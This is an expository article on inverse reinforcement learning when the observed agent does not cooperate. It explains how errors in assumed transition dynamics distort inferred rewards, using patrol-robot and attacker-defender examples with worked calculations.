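# Inverse reinforcement learning when the observed agent does not cooperate: the need to know its dynamics

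## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what must it know beforehand?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an observer tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, the observer starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), though control theorists had worked on the idea earlier under the name of inverse optimal control.

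*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) explains that the observed agent is conventionally called the expert and the observer the learner. The word "expert" is slightly unfortunate, because it means only that the learner treats the agent's behaviour as good for some reward, and the agent need not have goodwill or any special skill.

A learner that only needs to act like the expert can copy it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes how an expert solves a task from why it behaves as it does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the why, which is more useful when conditions change. If the floor gets slippery, a copied sequence of movements may stop working, but a learner that knows the goal is to reach the far door can plan a new way there. Engineers have used IRL to extract a helicopter pilot's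 preferences over 24 features of flight and then train a helicopter to perform the same manoeuvres. Others have used it to predict which routes taxis will take. Uncooperative experts mostly appear in prediction tasks, because predicting a rival's next move doesn't require its permission.

### The problem in symbols

Picture an observer at the end of a corridor, watching a robot on patrol. (The scene comes from Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, a dissertation in which one robot tries to slip past others.) Most IRL work would describe the patrol robot's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a model of an agent making one choice after another in a world that responds partly by chance. An MDP has five parts:

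M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function T, also called the dynamics, gives the probability T(s′|s,a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

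A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value from a state s is the total discounted reward the agent can expect by following it:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state.

In IRL, the learner has ⟨S, A, T, γ⟩, the MDP without its reward function R, which authors often write as MDP\R. It also has either the expert's policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories of the form (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁), and so on. The IRL problem is to find a reward function that best explains this behaviour.

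Many rewards explain the same behaviour perfectly, so choosing the "best" one requires a further criterion. If every reward is zero, for example, any patrol is optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the best route unchanged. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and they used a heuristic that picks the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods use other criteria, but each criterion adds an assumption that does not come from the observed behaviour.

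### What the learner takes as given

The problem statement makes the inputs look few. Written out for the corridor, the usual ones are these:

| Input | Symbol | In the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | S | Every position and heading the robot can have |
| Actions | A | Drive forward, turn left, turn right, stop |
| Transition function | T | "Forward" moves the robot one cell with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.1 |
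| Discount factor | γ | How much a reward at the far door counts when the robot is still ten cells away |
| Reward features | φ₁, φ₂, … | Standing at a door, making a turn, being near the charger |
| Choice rule | from R to π | The robot always takes the best action, or usually does |
| Complete observation | D | No pillar ever hides the robot from the observer |

A mistake in any of these inputs, even the ones that look minor, can distort the inferred reward. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, while with γ = 0.5 it keeps less than a thousandth. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.5 and observes the robot travelling ten cells to a door will infer that the door carries a very large reward.

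Features narrow the search. The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …, and looks only for the weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action. But the list of features has to be right. If the robot keeps returning to a particular window and no feature represents the window, the learner will attribute the visits to whatever feature is nearby.

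The choice rule connects reward to action. In its strictest form the expert never errs. A common softer form, which Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the expert. Q(s,a) is roughly the long-run reward the expert can expect if it takes action a now and continues in the same manner. This rule accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After watching her for six days, a learner that assumed optimal choice plus noise was very confident that she did not care about the task. A learner that allowed for procrastination never reached that conclusion.

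The learner often cannot observe everything the expert does. Occlusion, where some of the expert's states or actions are hidden, is routine for a robot with cheap sensors looking around a corner. Actions can be hard to see even when the expert is in plain view, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of a video in which one pilot nudges a control or nods to the other. They also point out that a learner that wrongly assumes an agent can perform an action may infer that the agent strongly values not performing it.

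The remaining item is the transition function, T. An influential 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir defines IRL as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert". Steinhardt and Evans note that this is reasonable for a person parking a car, because a driving simulator can supply T. Nothing can supply it when the behaviour comes from history books or online videos. T is also by far the largest item on the list. A corridor of 100 cells with four headings has 400 states, so with four actions T contains 400 × 4 × 400 = 640,000 probabilities. Most are zero, because the robot can only reach nearby cells in one step, but the learner still has to know which are not zero and what their values are. An earlier version of the survey, Arora and Doshi (2018), describes both knowing these probabilities and specifying a complete set of features as "challenging and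 often unrealistic".

### Three things "the expert's dynamics" can mean

Much of the confusion about whether a learner "knows the dynamics" arises because authors use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

"Dynamics" can mean the physics of the environment. The corridor has a ramp, a heavy door and a patch of polished floor, which would affect any machine that drove along it. A learner with access to the corridor can learn a good deal about them without the patrol robot's help, by going there when the robot is elsewhere.

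Dynamics can mean the expert's own capabilities. Two robots on the same floor may respond differently to the same command because one has a stronger motor or a worn wheel. Bogert makes this point about damaged and worn parts, whose effects the learner could not plausibly know beforehand. The learner can't discover these effects by driving its own robot down the corridor, because that only shows how its own wheels behave. The T in the MDP covers both the environment and the robot's capabilities, giving the probability that this robot, on this floor, ends up in s′.

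"The dynamics" can also mean the dynamics the expert believes in, since an agent chooses by what it expects its actions to do, and it may be mistaken. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and fitted a model of what the players seemed to think the controls did. This model explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics. Most IRL algorithms assume that the believed and real dynamics are the same. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, the standard method learned the wrong reward when they differed. For example, if a patrol robot's map shows a blocked passage as open, the robot will keep turning into it, and a learner with perfect knowledge of the building may conclude that the robot is rewarded for entering dead ends. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed, from which the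 learner infers that the person likes walking. That person is wrong about the state of the world rather than about how actions work, but the inference fails in the same way.

Which of the three matters depends on the learner's purpose. To explain why the robot chose a turn, the learner needs the believed dynamics. To predict where the robot will be in a minute, it also needs the real dynamics, including the effect of the worn wheel. The two are probably similar when the expert is well practised in a familiar place, which is why so much of the literature can use a single T for both.

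### Experts that do not help

Researchers often study IRL with an expert who cooperates with the learner. The clearest case is cooperative IRL, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the same reward, so both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns.

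In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples, and began with no idea of θ, learns only that θ is below a half. Its best guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot concludes that the human is more or less indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The helpful human therefore does not behave as an expert working alone would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that behaving as if alone is in general not the best way to teach the robot,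 even when the robot expects it.

An expert can help by doing more than choosing a good demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner picks the dynamics under which the expert performs the task, so as to infer the reward from as few demonstrations as possible. This requires a very cooperative expert. The learner still needs T when the expert cooperates, since the definition of the cooperative game includes a transition function, just as the MDP does. But T is much easier to obtain, because a willing expert can answer questions, provide a specification or show what happens when it tries something it would normally avoid.

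A non-cooperative expert offers none of this, for one of several reasons. It may be indifferent, as when the patrol robot belongs to a warehouse firm that has never heard of the observer. Classical IRL assumes this kind of expert. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the two assumptions: the learner watches passively, and the expert acts as if the learner were not there. The robot pursues its real goals, so the theory fits its behaviour, but it will never drive down the side corridor just to show the observer how it corners.

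The expert may also be a rival that does not know it is being watched. Suppose the observer is an intruder who wants to cross the corridor unseen. The robot's behaviour is still not meant to deceive, but its owner now has a reason to keep the robot's specifications secret. The observer cannot easily experiment either, because dropping a crate in the robot's path would reveal the intruder's presence.

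The hardest case is the strategic expert, which knows or suspects that it is being watched and chooses its actions partly for what they reveal. A patrol robot, for example, may linger outside an empty storeroom because someone is watching. The choice rule then fails along with the other assumptions. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of encounter as a game between an attacker inside a computer network and a defender. The attacker may be after payment details or a machine that controls physical equipment, and it does better if the defender cannot tell which. The paper's historical example is Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception in the Second World War that misled Germany about where the landings in France would come.

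Real experts do not always fit these groups. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) deals with pairs of agents whose rewards partly overlap, which is probably the most common situation. For example, two drivers merging onto a motorway both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Whether the expert will do anything to make itself understood matters more for the learner than how far the aims conflict.

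If the expert does not cooperate, the learner has to get the transition function some other way or manage without it. Can the learner still infer what the expert wants without being told how the expert's actions change the world, and what would it have to know instead?

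## Where do the dynamics enter the calculation?

An observer can infer what an agent wants from its actions only if it knows what those actions lead to. If the "turn left" command takes the patrol robot left at a junction, the observer can infer from that command that the robot prefers whatever lies that way. But if the steering were faulty and the command usually sent the robot straight on, the same command would suggest a different goal.

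Most IRL methods follow a loop that Arora and Doshi set out as a template. The learner guesses a reward, solves the MDP to find how the expert would behave if the guess were right, compares that with what the expert did, and adjusts the guess. The solving step uses T, so the learner needs T on every pass through the loop. One standard way to solve an MDP is to sweep through the states repeatedly, updating the value of each from the values of the states that could follow it. One sweep takes roughly |A||S|² operations, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with a similar literature in economics. For the corridor, that is about 640,000 operations, one for each entry in T.

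### Ng and Russell's optimality condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy. They give a single condition that describes every reward that makes this policy optimal. The reward R here depends only on the state, so with n states it is a column of n numbers.

For each action a, let P_a be the n-by-n matrix whose row s gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s. Together, these matrices are T written in matrix form. P_opt is the matrix for the expert's policy. Its row s is row s of P_a, where a is the action the expert takes in state s.

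The value of a state under the expert's policy is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

V = R + γP_opt V

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_opt)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore:

V = (I − γP_opt)⁻¹R

The inverse of I − γP_opt exists because each row of P_opt sums to 1 and γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_opt + γ²P_opt² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert starting in s.

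The policy is optimal if the expert could not do better in any state by switching to a different action. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it cancels out of the comparison. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, shows, this leaves P_opt V ≥ P_a V for every alternative action a. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

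(P_opt − P_a)(I − γP_opt)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The matrix inverse turns immediate rewards into long-run values. The difference P_opt − P_a shows how much more or less likely each next state is under the expert's action than under the alternative. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the condition is necessary and sufficient for the policy to be optimal, and that the inequality is strict exactly when the policy is the only optimal one.

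T is in every part of this expression except R. The condition also contains P_a for actions that the expert never takes. If a robot always drives forward, an observer never finds out where a right turn would have taken it, but the calculation requires the transition probabilities for that turn.

A corridor with only two cells, a hall and a door, shows how the condition works. "Forward" takes the robot from the hall to the door with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. At the door, "forward" does nothing. "Stop" leaves the robot where it is. The robot always chooses "forward", so the rows of P_opt are (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), while P_stop is the identity matrix. With γ = 0.9, the condition for the hall works out as:

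0.99 × (R_door − R_hall) ≥ 0

So the policy is optimal whenever the door is worth at least as much as the hall. If "forward" worked only 10% of the time, the 0.99 would become 0.53, and the learner would still conclude that the door is worth at least as much.

The exact probabilities matter because they affect which of the many possible rewards Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule picks. The rule, a linear program, adds up the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best action over all the states, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. If the penalty is 0.7 per unit of reward, a learner that believes "forward" works 90% of the time gives the door the highest reward allowed and the hall the lowest. For a learner that believes "forward" works 10% of the time, the penalty for any nonzero reward outweighs the gaps it creates, so the learner assigns zero reward to every state.

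Small errors in T are sometimes harmless. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives conditions under which a reward computed from estimated transition matrices still makes the expert's policy optimal under the true ones. One condition is that some reward separates that policy from its alternatives by a clear margin.

### Feature matching and maximum entropy

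When the learner has only trajectories, one family of methods compares the learner's expected feature totals with the expert's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of these totals, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call feature expectations in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. They show that if the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's, for any weight vector of length 1 or less. That is enough for a learner that wants to do the task as well as the expert, but less useful for one that wants to know the expert's goal, because the learner may never find the expert's weights.

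The learner can get the expert's totals by adding up features along the observed trajectories, and this doesn't require T. To get the totals for a candidate policy, it has to work out where that policy would go. Let D_t(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. Starting from the known starting state, the learner computes:

D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a D_t(s) π(a|s) T(s′|s,a)

The chance of being in s′ at the next step is the sum, over every state and action, of the chance of being in that state, taking that action and landing in s′. Adding D_t(s) over all the steps gives D(s), the expected number of visits to s.

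Many policies can match the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the possible explanations by assuming as little as possible beyond the match. In a world without chance, this makes each path exponentially more likely the higher its total reward, so two paths with equal rewards are equally likely. When actions can have random outcomes, the model multiplies in the transition probabilities along the path:

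P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path) × Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

This is an approximation, which assumes that chance has only a limited effect on the expert's behaviour.

To fit the weights, the learner starts with a guess and repeats three steps. The first is a backward pass, which finds the policy that the current weights imply. The learner sets Z(s) = 1 for every state and then repeatedly computes:

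Z(s,a) = exp(R(s)) Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ_a Z(s,a)

The probability of taking action a in state s is then Z(s,a)/Z(s). Next, the learner runs the recursion for D forward with this policy to get the expected visits. Finally, it updates the weights:

w ← w + η [ f̃ − Σ_s D(s)φ(s) ]

Here f̃ is the expert's average feature total and η is a small step size. If the expert spends more time at doors than the model predicts, the weight on doors goes up. The bracketed term is zero at the optimum.

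T appears in both the backward and the forward pass. The learner must repeat both passes each time w changes, because the change alters the policy and therefore the expected visits. Rawat and Rust class the method as model-based and list knowledge of the transition probabilities among its requirements. Some later methods instead estimate the same totals from sampled transitions.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a problem where T took almost no work to obtain. They had GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and a road network with over 300,000 road segments. A driver who turns left at a junction ends up on the road to the left, so the researchers could take the transition function from the map. When they gave the model the start and end of a trip outside its training data, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's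 route, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

An observer has no map of this kind for a hostile patrol. In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, Bogert and Doshi (2014) had a robot watch two patrollers from a spot with a limited view and then try to reach a goal undetected. They took the states from the floor plan, but they also had to specify how reliably the patrollers moved. They assumed that any action fails 33% of the time, and that the patroller then takes a different action at random.

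Suppose a learner assumes that a robot fails 33% of the time, when it actually fails 10% of the time, and that a robot stays put when it fails. In the cell before the door, the real robot tries to drive forward 60% of the time and otherwise stops, so it reaches the door 54% of the time. With the same policy, the learner's model robot would reach it only 40% of the time. The update therefore raises the reward for the door until the model robot tries to drive forward about 81% of the time, because 0.81 × 0.67 ≈ 0.54. As a result, the learner attributes the robot's reliability to a higher reward for the door. The observed commands could expose the error, since the real robot tries to drive forward only 60% of the time. But if the features describe only states, the update compares visits to the door and doesn't use the commands that led there.

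### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a prior P(R), which represents what it thinks before watching, and updates it with each action it observes:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(αQ*(s,a;R)) / Σ_{a′} exp(αQ*(s,a′;R))

The product runs over the observed pairs of states and actions. Q*(s,a;R) is the total discounted reward the expert would get under R by taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. The sensitivity α sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at very high values of α it almost never makes a mistake.

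T doesn't appear in this formula, but it is inside Q*:

Q*(s,a;R) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) max_{a′} Q*(s′,a′;R)

So the learner can't tell how likely an action was under a candidate reward without knowing where that action and the ones after it lead. The denominator also includes the actions the expert turned down. Ramachandran and Amir explore the candidate rewards with a random walk, which in its basic form requires new Q* values for each new candidate.

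Bayesian IRL is related to the other two methods. Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's result that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin solution is the most probable reward under a particular prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. They also point out that Bayesian IRL allows for mistakes in the expert's observed choices but values actions using Q*, which is calculated as if the expert will make no mistakes in future. Later maximum entropy methods also allow for randomness in the expert's future choices when valuing an action.

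A Bayesian learner that is given a fixed T computes a posterior over the reward alone, so the uncertainty it reports does not include the possibility that T is wrong. The posterior includes that possibility only if the learner also treats T as unknown.

### A worked example with two targets

Suppose an attacker repeatedly chooses between two targets. An attack on target Y always succeeds and is worth 1 to the attacker. An attack on target X succeeds with probability p = 0.3, and is worth 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A defender watches the attacker's choices and tries to infer what a successful attack on X is worth. The defender already knows the value of Y and that the attacker chooses by the logistic rule with sensitivity α = 1.

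Each attack is a separate decision with no later consequences, so the value of each action is just its expected reward:

Q(Y) = 1

Q(X) = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

Under the logistic rule, the difference between these values equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more often the attacker picks Y than X:

log [π(Y)/π(X)] = Q(Y) − Q(X) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

The attacker therefore chooses Y with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60% of the time.

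The defender watches for long enough to measure the 0.4 accurately. But it thinks that an attack on X would succeed 90% of the time, perhaps because its own staff managed nine break-ins out of ten in a drill. It writes x for the unknown worth of X and solves:

0.4 = 1 − 0.9x

x = 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67

The defender concludes that the attacker values X less than Y, when the attacker actually values X twice as much as Y. The attacker mostly avoids X because X is hard to take, and the defender has mistaken this difficulty for a lack of interest. If the defender guards whatever it thinks the attacker values most, it will guard the wrong target.

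The assumption doesn't have to be as far off as 0.9 for this to happen. The choices reveal only that p × x = 0.6, so the inferred worth of X is 0.6 divided by whatever p the defender assumes:

| Assumed p | Inferred worth of X | Target that seems more valuable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | X |
| 0.3 (the truth) | 2.00 | X |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | X |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | Y |

Any assumed p above 0.6 reverses the order.

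Ng and Russell's condition fails in the same way. If the attacker never made mistakes, it would always choose Y, and the condition would reduce to 1 ≥ p × x. With the true p of 0.3, X could be worth up to 3.33, but if the defender assumes p = 0.9, the limit falls to 1.11. The defender then rules out the true value of 2 before choosing among the remaining rewards.

More data on the attacker's choices does not help. After 100 choices, the defender would estimate x at about 0.67 with a standard error of 0.23, so it could not be sure that X is worth less than Y. After 10,000 choices, the standard error would be 0.02, and the defender would be almost certain of the wrong order. Extra choices give a more precise estimate of how often the attacker chooses X (0.4), but the error is in the defender's value for p (0.9), which it never checks. Testing the model on new choices would not reveal the mistake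 either, because with p = 0.9 and x = 0.67 it correctly predicts that the attacker will choose Y 60% of the time.

The defender's prediction is right until circumstances change, because its error in the reward cancels its error in the dynamics. Suppose the attacker acquires a tool that raises its true chance of taking X to 0.9. X is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per attempt, and the attacker starts choosing it 69% of the time. The defender already thought p was 0.9, so it expects no change.

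The learner must know the right p and also use it as the expert does. Rawat and Rust note that the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL is biased towards risk-seeking when outcomes are random. It scores a gamble by averaging the exponentials of the possible rewards, which gives too much weight to the lucky outcome. In this example, a defender using that version with the correct p of 0.3 would solve log(0.3eˣ + 0.7) = 0.6 and infer that X is worth 1.32, which is the right order but well below the true value of 2. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes the bias by counting only the randomness in the expert's choices, and would give 2.

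Seeing how the attacks turn out would help the defender estimate p. In 100 choices, the attacker would try X about 40 times and succeed about 12 times if p is 0.3, or about 36 times if p is 0.9. This works only if the attacker's belief about p is correct. If the attacker believes it succeeds 30% of the time but actually succeeds 50% of the time, a defender that measures the actual rate perfectly will infer that X is worth 1.2 instead of 2.

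## Why are the dynamics of an uncooperative expert hard to learn?

The obvious way to learn an expert's dynamics is to count where each action takes it from each state. With enough observations, the proportions approach the true probabilities. Bogert and Doshi (2015), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation*, accept that a learner could get a patrol robot's whole transition function this way if it could observe the robot fully and for long enough. Their observer can't, because it is hiding, sees only part of the route and has limited time. In one set of Bogert's trials with physical robots, the observer watched for at most six minutes, or 180 two-second steps per patroller. The corridor described earlier, with 400 states and four actions, has 1,600 combinations of state and action.

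More time would help with a shortage of entries, but several of the other obstacles remain however long the learner watches.

### Actions the expert never takes

A competent expert avoids bad actions, so the learner doesn't see where those actions lead. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that demonstrations show only desired behaviour in desired states, which often makes it impossible to estimate an accurate transition model from them. Suppose the corridor is a single row of 100 cells. A robot that drives up and down it passes through about 200 of the 400 states and takes one action in each. The learner therefore sees the results of about 200 of the 1,600 state-action combinations, and further laps add nothing about the other 1,400, which Ng and Russell's condition also requires.

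*Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that even infinite data can leave this gap open. In its example, an expert chooses between two actions. The first always leads to a state with reward 0. The second leads to the same state in world A, but to a state with reward 1 in world B. The expert always takes the first action. The proposed reward explains this behaviour perfectly in world A but badly in world B, where the expert gives up a reward of 1 every time. The recordings from both worlds are identical, so no algorithm can tell from them how well the reward fits.

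An expert that makes mistakes reveals more about its dynamics, but large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. Under the logistic choice rule with α = 1, an expert with two options picks the worse one about once in 150 choices if it is worse by 5, and about once in 22,000 if it is worse by 10. An observer therefore sees the results of small mistakes well before those of disastrous ones.

A cooperative expert would try the missing actions on request. Bogert suggests that a learner able to steer the expert towards states of interest would learn more completely. Arora and Doshi describe an existing method in which the learner asks for demonstrations in the states where it is most uncertain about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes the example of a laboratory that changes the mass or friction of an object before a human operator handles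 it again. By choosing the conditions well, the paper's learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. A learner watching a rival on patrol cannot use this approach, because it cannot ask the rival to repeat the patrol under different conditions, such as on a wet floor.

Some of the theory assumes even more access. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that earlier work let the learner choose any state and action and receive a sample of the next state. The paper drops this assumption and has the learner explore the environment for itself. That is more realistic but, as with the worn wheel, the learner finds out only what its own actions do. Herman and colleagues note that many applications have no realistic simulator and no way to query the environment.

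An uncooperative expert may also avoid good actions on purpose. Suppose a patrol robot can drive at twice its usual speed but does so only when chasing an intruder. Anyone planning to cross the corridor would want to know this, but couldn't learn it by watching the robot when there is no intruder. A cooperative expert would demonstrate its top speed. If an expert has no reason to hide anything, the learner can guess that it avoids an action because the action is poor, but that guess may be wrong when the expert is strategic.

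Designers of security patrols have mostly tried to conceal the route instead. Bogert notes that the patrols use randomised movements, which are hard to learn from observation. Randomising may help a learner estimate the dynamics, because a robot that varies its movements shows the results of more actions. In the game of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can disguise its goal but not what it is able to do, because the transition function is given as part of the game.

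### Things the observer cannot see

The learner cannot see some of the expert's actions. If a camera drops frames at random, the learner can discard the damaged records or fill them in with averages. Bogert points out that these remedies fail when the same places are always hidden, such as when a pillar blocks the learner's view of part of the corridor. In some of his simulated patrols, the learner could see only 14% of the patrolled area.

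Bogert also simulated a drone tracking a fugitive across a grid, where foliage could hide the two sectors that might be the fugitive's safe destination. Standard maximum entropy IRL failed when the relevant features appeared in none of the observed trajectories. Removing the hidden sectors from the model would not solve this, because the fugitive may be heading for one of them. The learner also has no record of how reliably the fugitive moves through those sectors.

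An observer can fill these gaps by watching from somewhere else, but not by watching for longer from the same spot. In another version of the simulation, the drone changed position between trajectories, so different sectors were hidden each time. An observer on the ground has less freedom to move. The one in Bogert's patrol experiments stays still while it gathers data because moving would risk detection.

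A cooperative expert can perform in a motion-capture laboratory, but even that may not record everything. Bogert had a person sort balls into bins while a system tracked the person's arm. Soft clay balls represented ripe fruit and had to be handled gently, but the system couldn't measure how hard the hand squeezed. The learner's only clue was how long each grab and release took. A willing person could at least have described their grip or worn a pressure sensor.

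Even an observer with a perfect view may be unable to detect wear and damage. In Bogert's simulations, including one in which a patroller had a damaged wheel, a robot that failed to complete a move usually stayed where it was. To an observer that sees positions but not commands, this looks the same as a decision to stop. The earlier robot that moved forward 54% of the time tried to do so 60% of the time and usually succeeded. A robot with a bad wheel would also move forward 54% of the time if it tried 90% of the time and succeeded in 60% of its attempts. The observer couldn't tell the two robots apart however long it watched that cell.

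If the observer can see the robot's commands, more observation helps, because the observer can count how often each action the robot uses succeeds. But observation may not reveal capabilities the agent hasn't used. For example, an attacker may have a tool that it has had no reason to use, and the defender's logs will contain no trace of it. A cooperative owner could settle most of these questions by sharing the robot's command log and service record, or by letting the learner inspect the robot.

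### Dynamics that shift

When the learner acts as well as watches, the expert's transitions depend partly on what the learner does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* gives the example of a person in a maze whose doors only a robot can open. Walking north gets the person through a doorway only if the robot has opened the door.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) describes this dependence precisely. Once the learner commits to a policy π, and the expert knows it, the expert faces an ordinary MDP with a transition function that depends on π. If b is the learner's action, this function is an average over the actions the learner might take:

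T_π(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b)

The earlier example of an attacker with two targets shows how this can mislead a defender. Suppose an attack on X succeeds 90% of the time when X is unguarded and 10% when it is guarded. If the defender guards X three-quarters of the time, the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The defender measures this rate and correctly infers that X is worth 2 to the attacker.

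The defender then moves some guards elsewhere, leaving X guarded only a quarter of the time. The chance of success rises to 0.7, so an attempt on X is now worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. An attacker that knows the new schedule will choose X about 60% of the time. If the defender still assumes a 0.3 chance of success, it will solve 0.3x − 1 = 0.4 and infer that X is worth 4.67 to the attacker. It will think that the attacker's interest in X has more than doubled, when only the guard schedule has changed.

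More observation can solve this problem if the defender tallies guarded and unguarded attacks separately, because the success rate of each has not changed. The learner then needs a larger table, with an entry for every combination of its own action and the expert's. The algorithm in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* collects new trajectories each time the learner's policy changes.

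In a cooperative game, the dependence on the learner's policy is useful because the learner can announce different policies to set the expert different problems, and learn from each response. A rival attacker, however, has to guess the defender's guard schedule, so its choices reflect a guess that the defender can't see and that may be out of date.

The expert and its surroundings can also change for reasons unrelated to the learner's strategy. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning from past behaviour is useful only if goals stay the same between learning and use. In computer security, both the attacker's goals and the structure of the system may change frequently, and accurate attack logs are hard to obtain.

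To estimate the 0.3 success rate with a standard error of 0.05, the defender needs to see about 84 attacks on X. The attacker chooses X only 40% of the time, so this takes about 210 attacks in total. If engineers alter the network after every 100 attacks, the defender never collects enough data on any one version. Combining the logs gives more data, but most of it comes from networks that no longer exist. A cooperative expert would say when its goals or equipment had changed. Zhang and colleagues instead have the defender learn and act at the same time, although the attacker's goal stays fixed in their game.

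### Is the physics common knowledge?

One might object that this difficulty matters little, because the learner is in the same physical world as the expert and can work out what actions do without watching the expert.

In some settings, an observer can learn the dynamics without watching the expert. The rules of chess give the exact result of every legal move, including those a strong player would never make. A road map does much the same for a taxi driver's turns. If an observer owns a patrol robot identical to its rival's and can drive it in a similar corridor, it can test the turns that the rival's robot never makes. Public rules and identical machines are most useful for learning the effects of actions that the expert avoids, which are the hardest to learn by watching.

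Even in chess, the rules do not determine the whole transition function. The position at a player's next turn depends on the opponent's reply, so the player chooses a move based on the reply it expects. A beginner may also not know all the rules. One who has never heard of *en passant*, a special pawn capture, will play as if it were impossible, and an observer who assumes the beginner knows the rule may misread the beginner's aims.

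Bogert argues that physical laws limit how a robot can move, so a learner can often work out where each action is *meant* to lead. How often the action succeeds remains unknown. For the corridor, knowing the intended outcomes reduces 640,000 unknown probabilities to 1,600 success rates, plus a rule for what happens after a failure. But as the example of the two targets showed, an error in a success rate is enough to distort the inferred reward. Arora and Doshi likewise stress that the learner must model noise in the expert's motors precisely.

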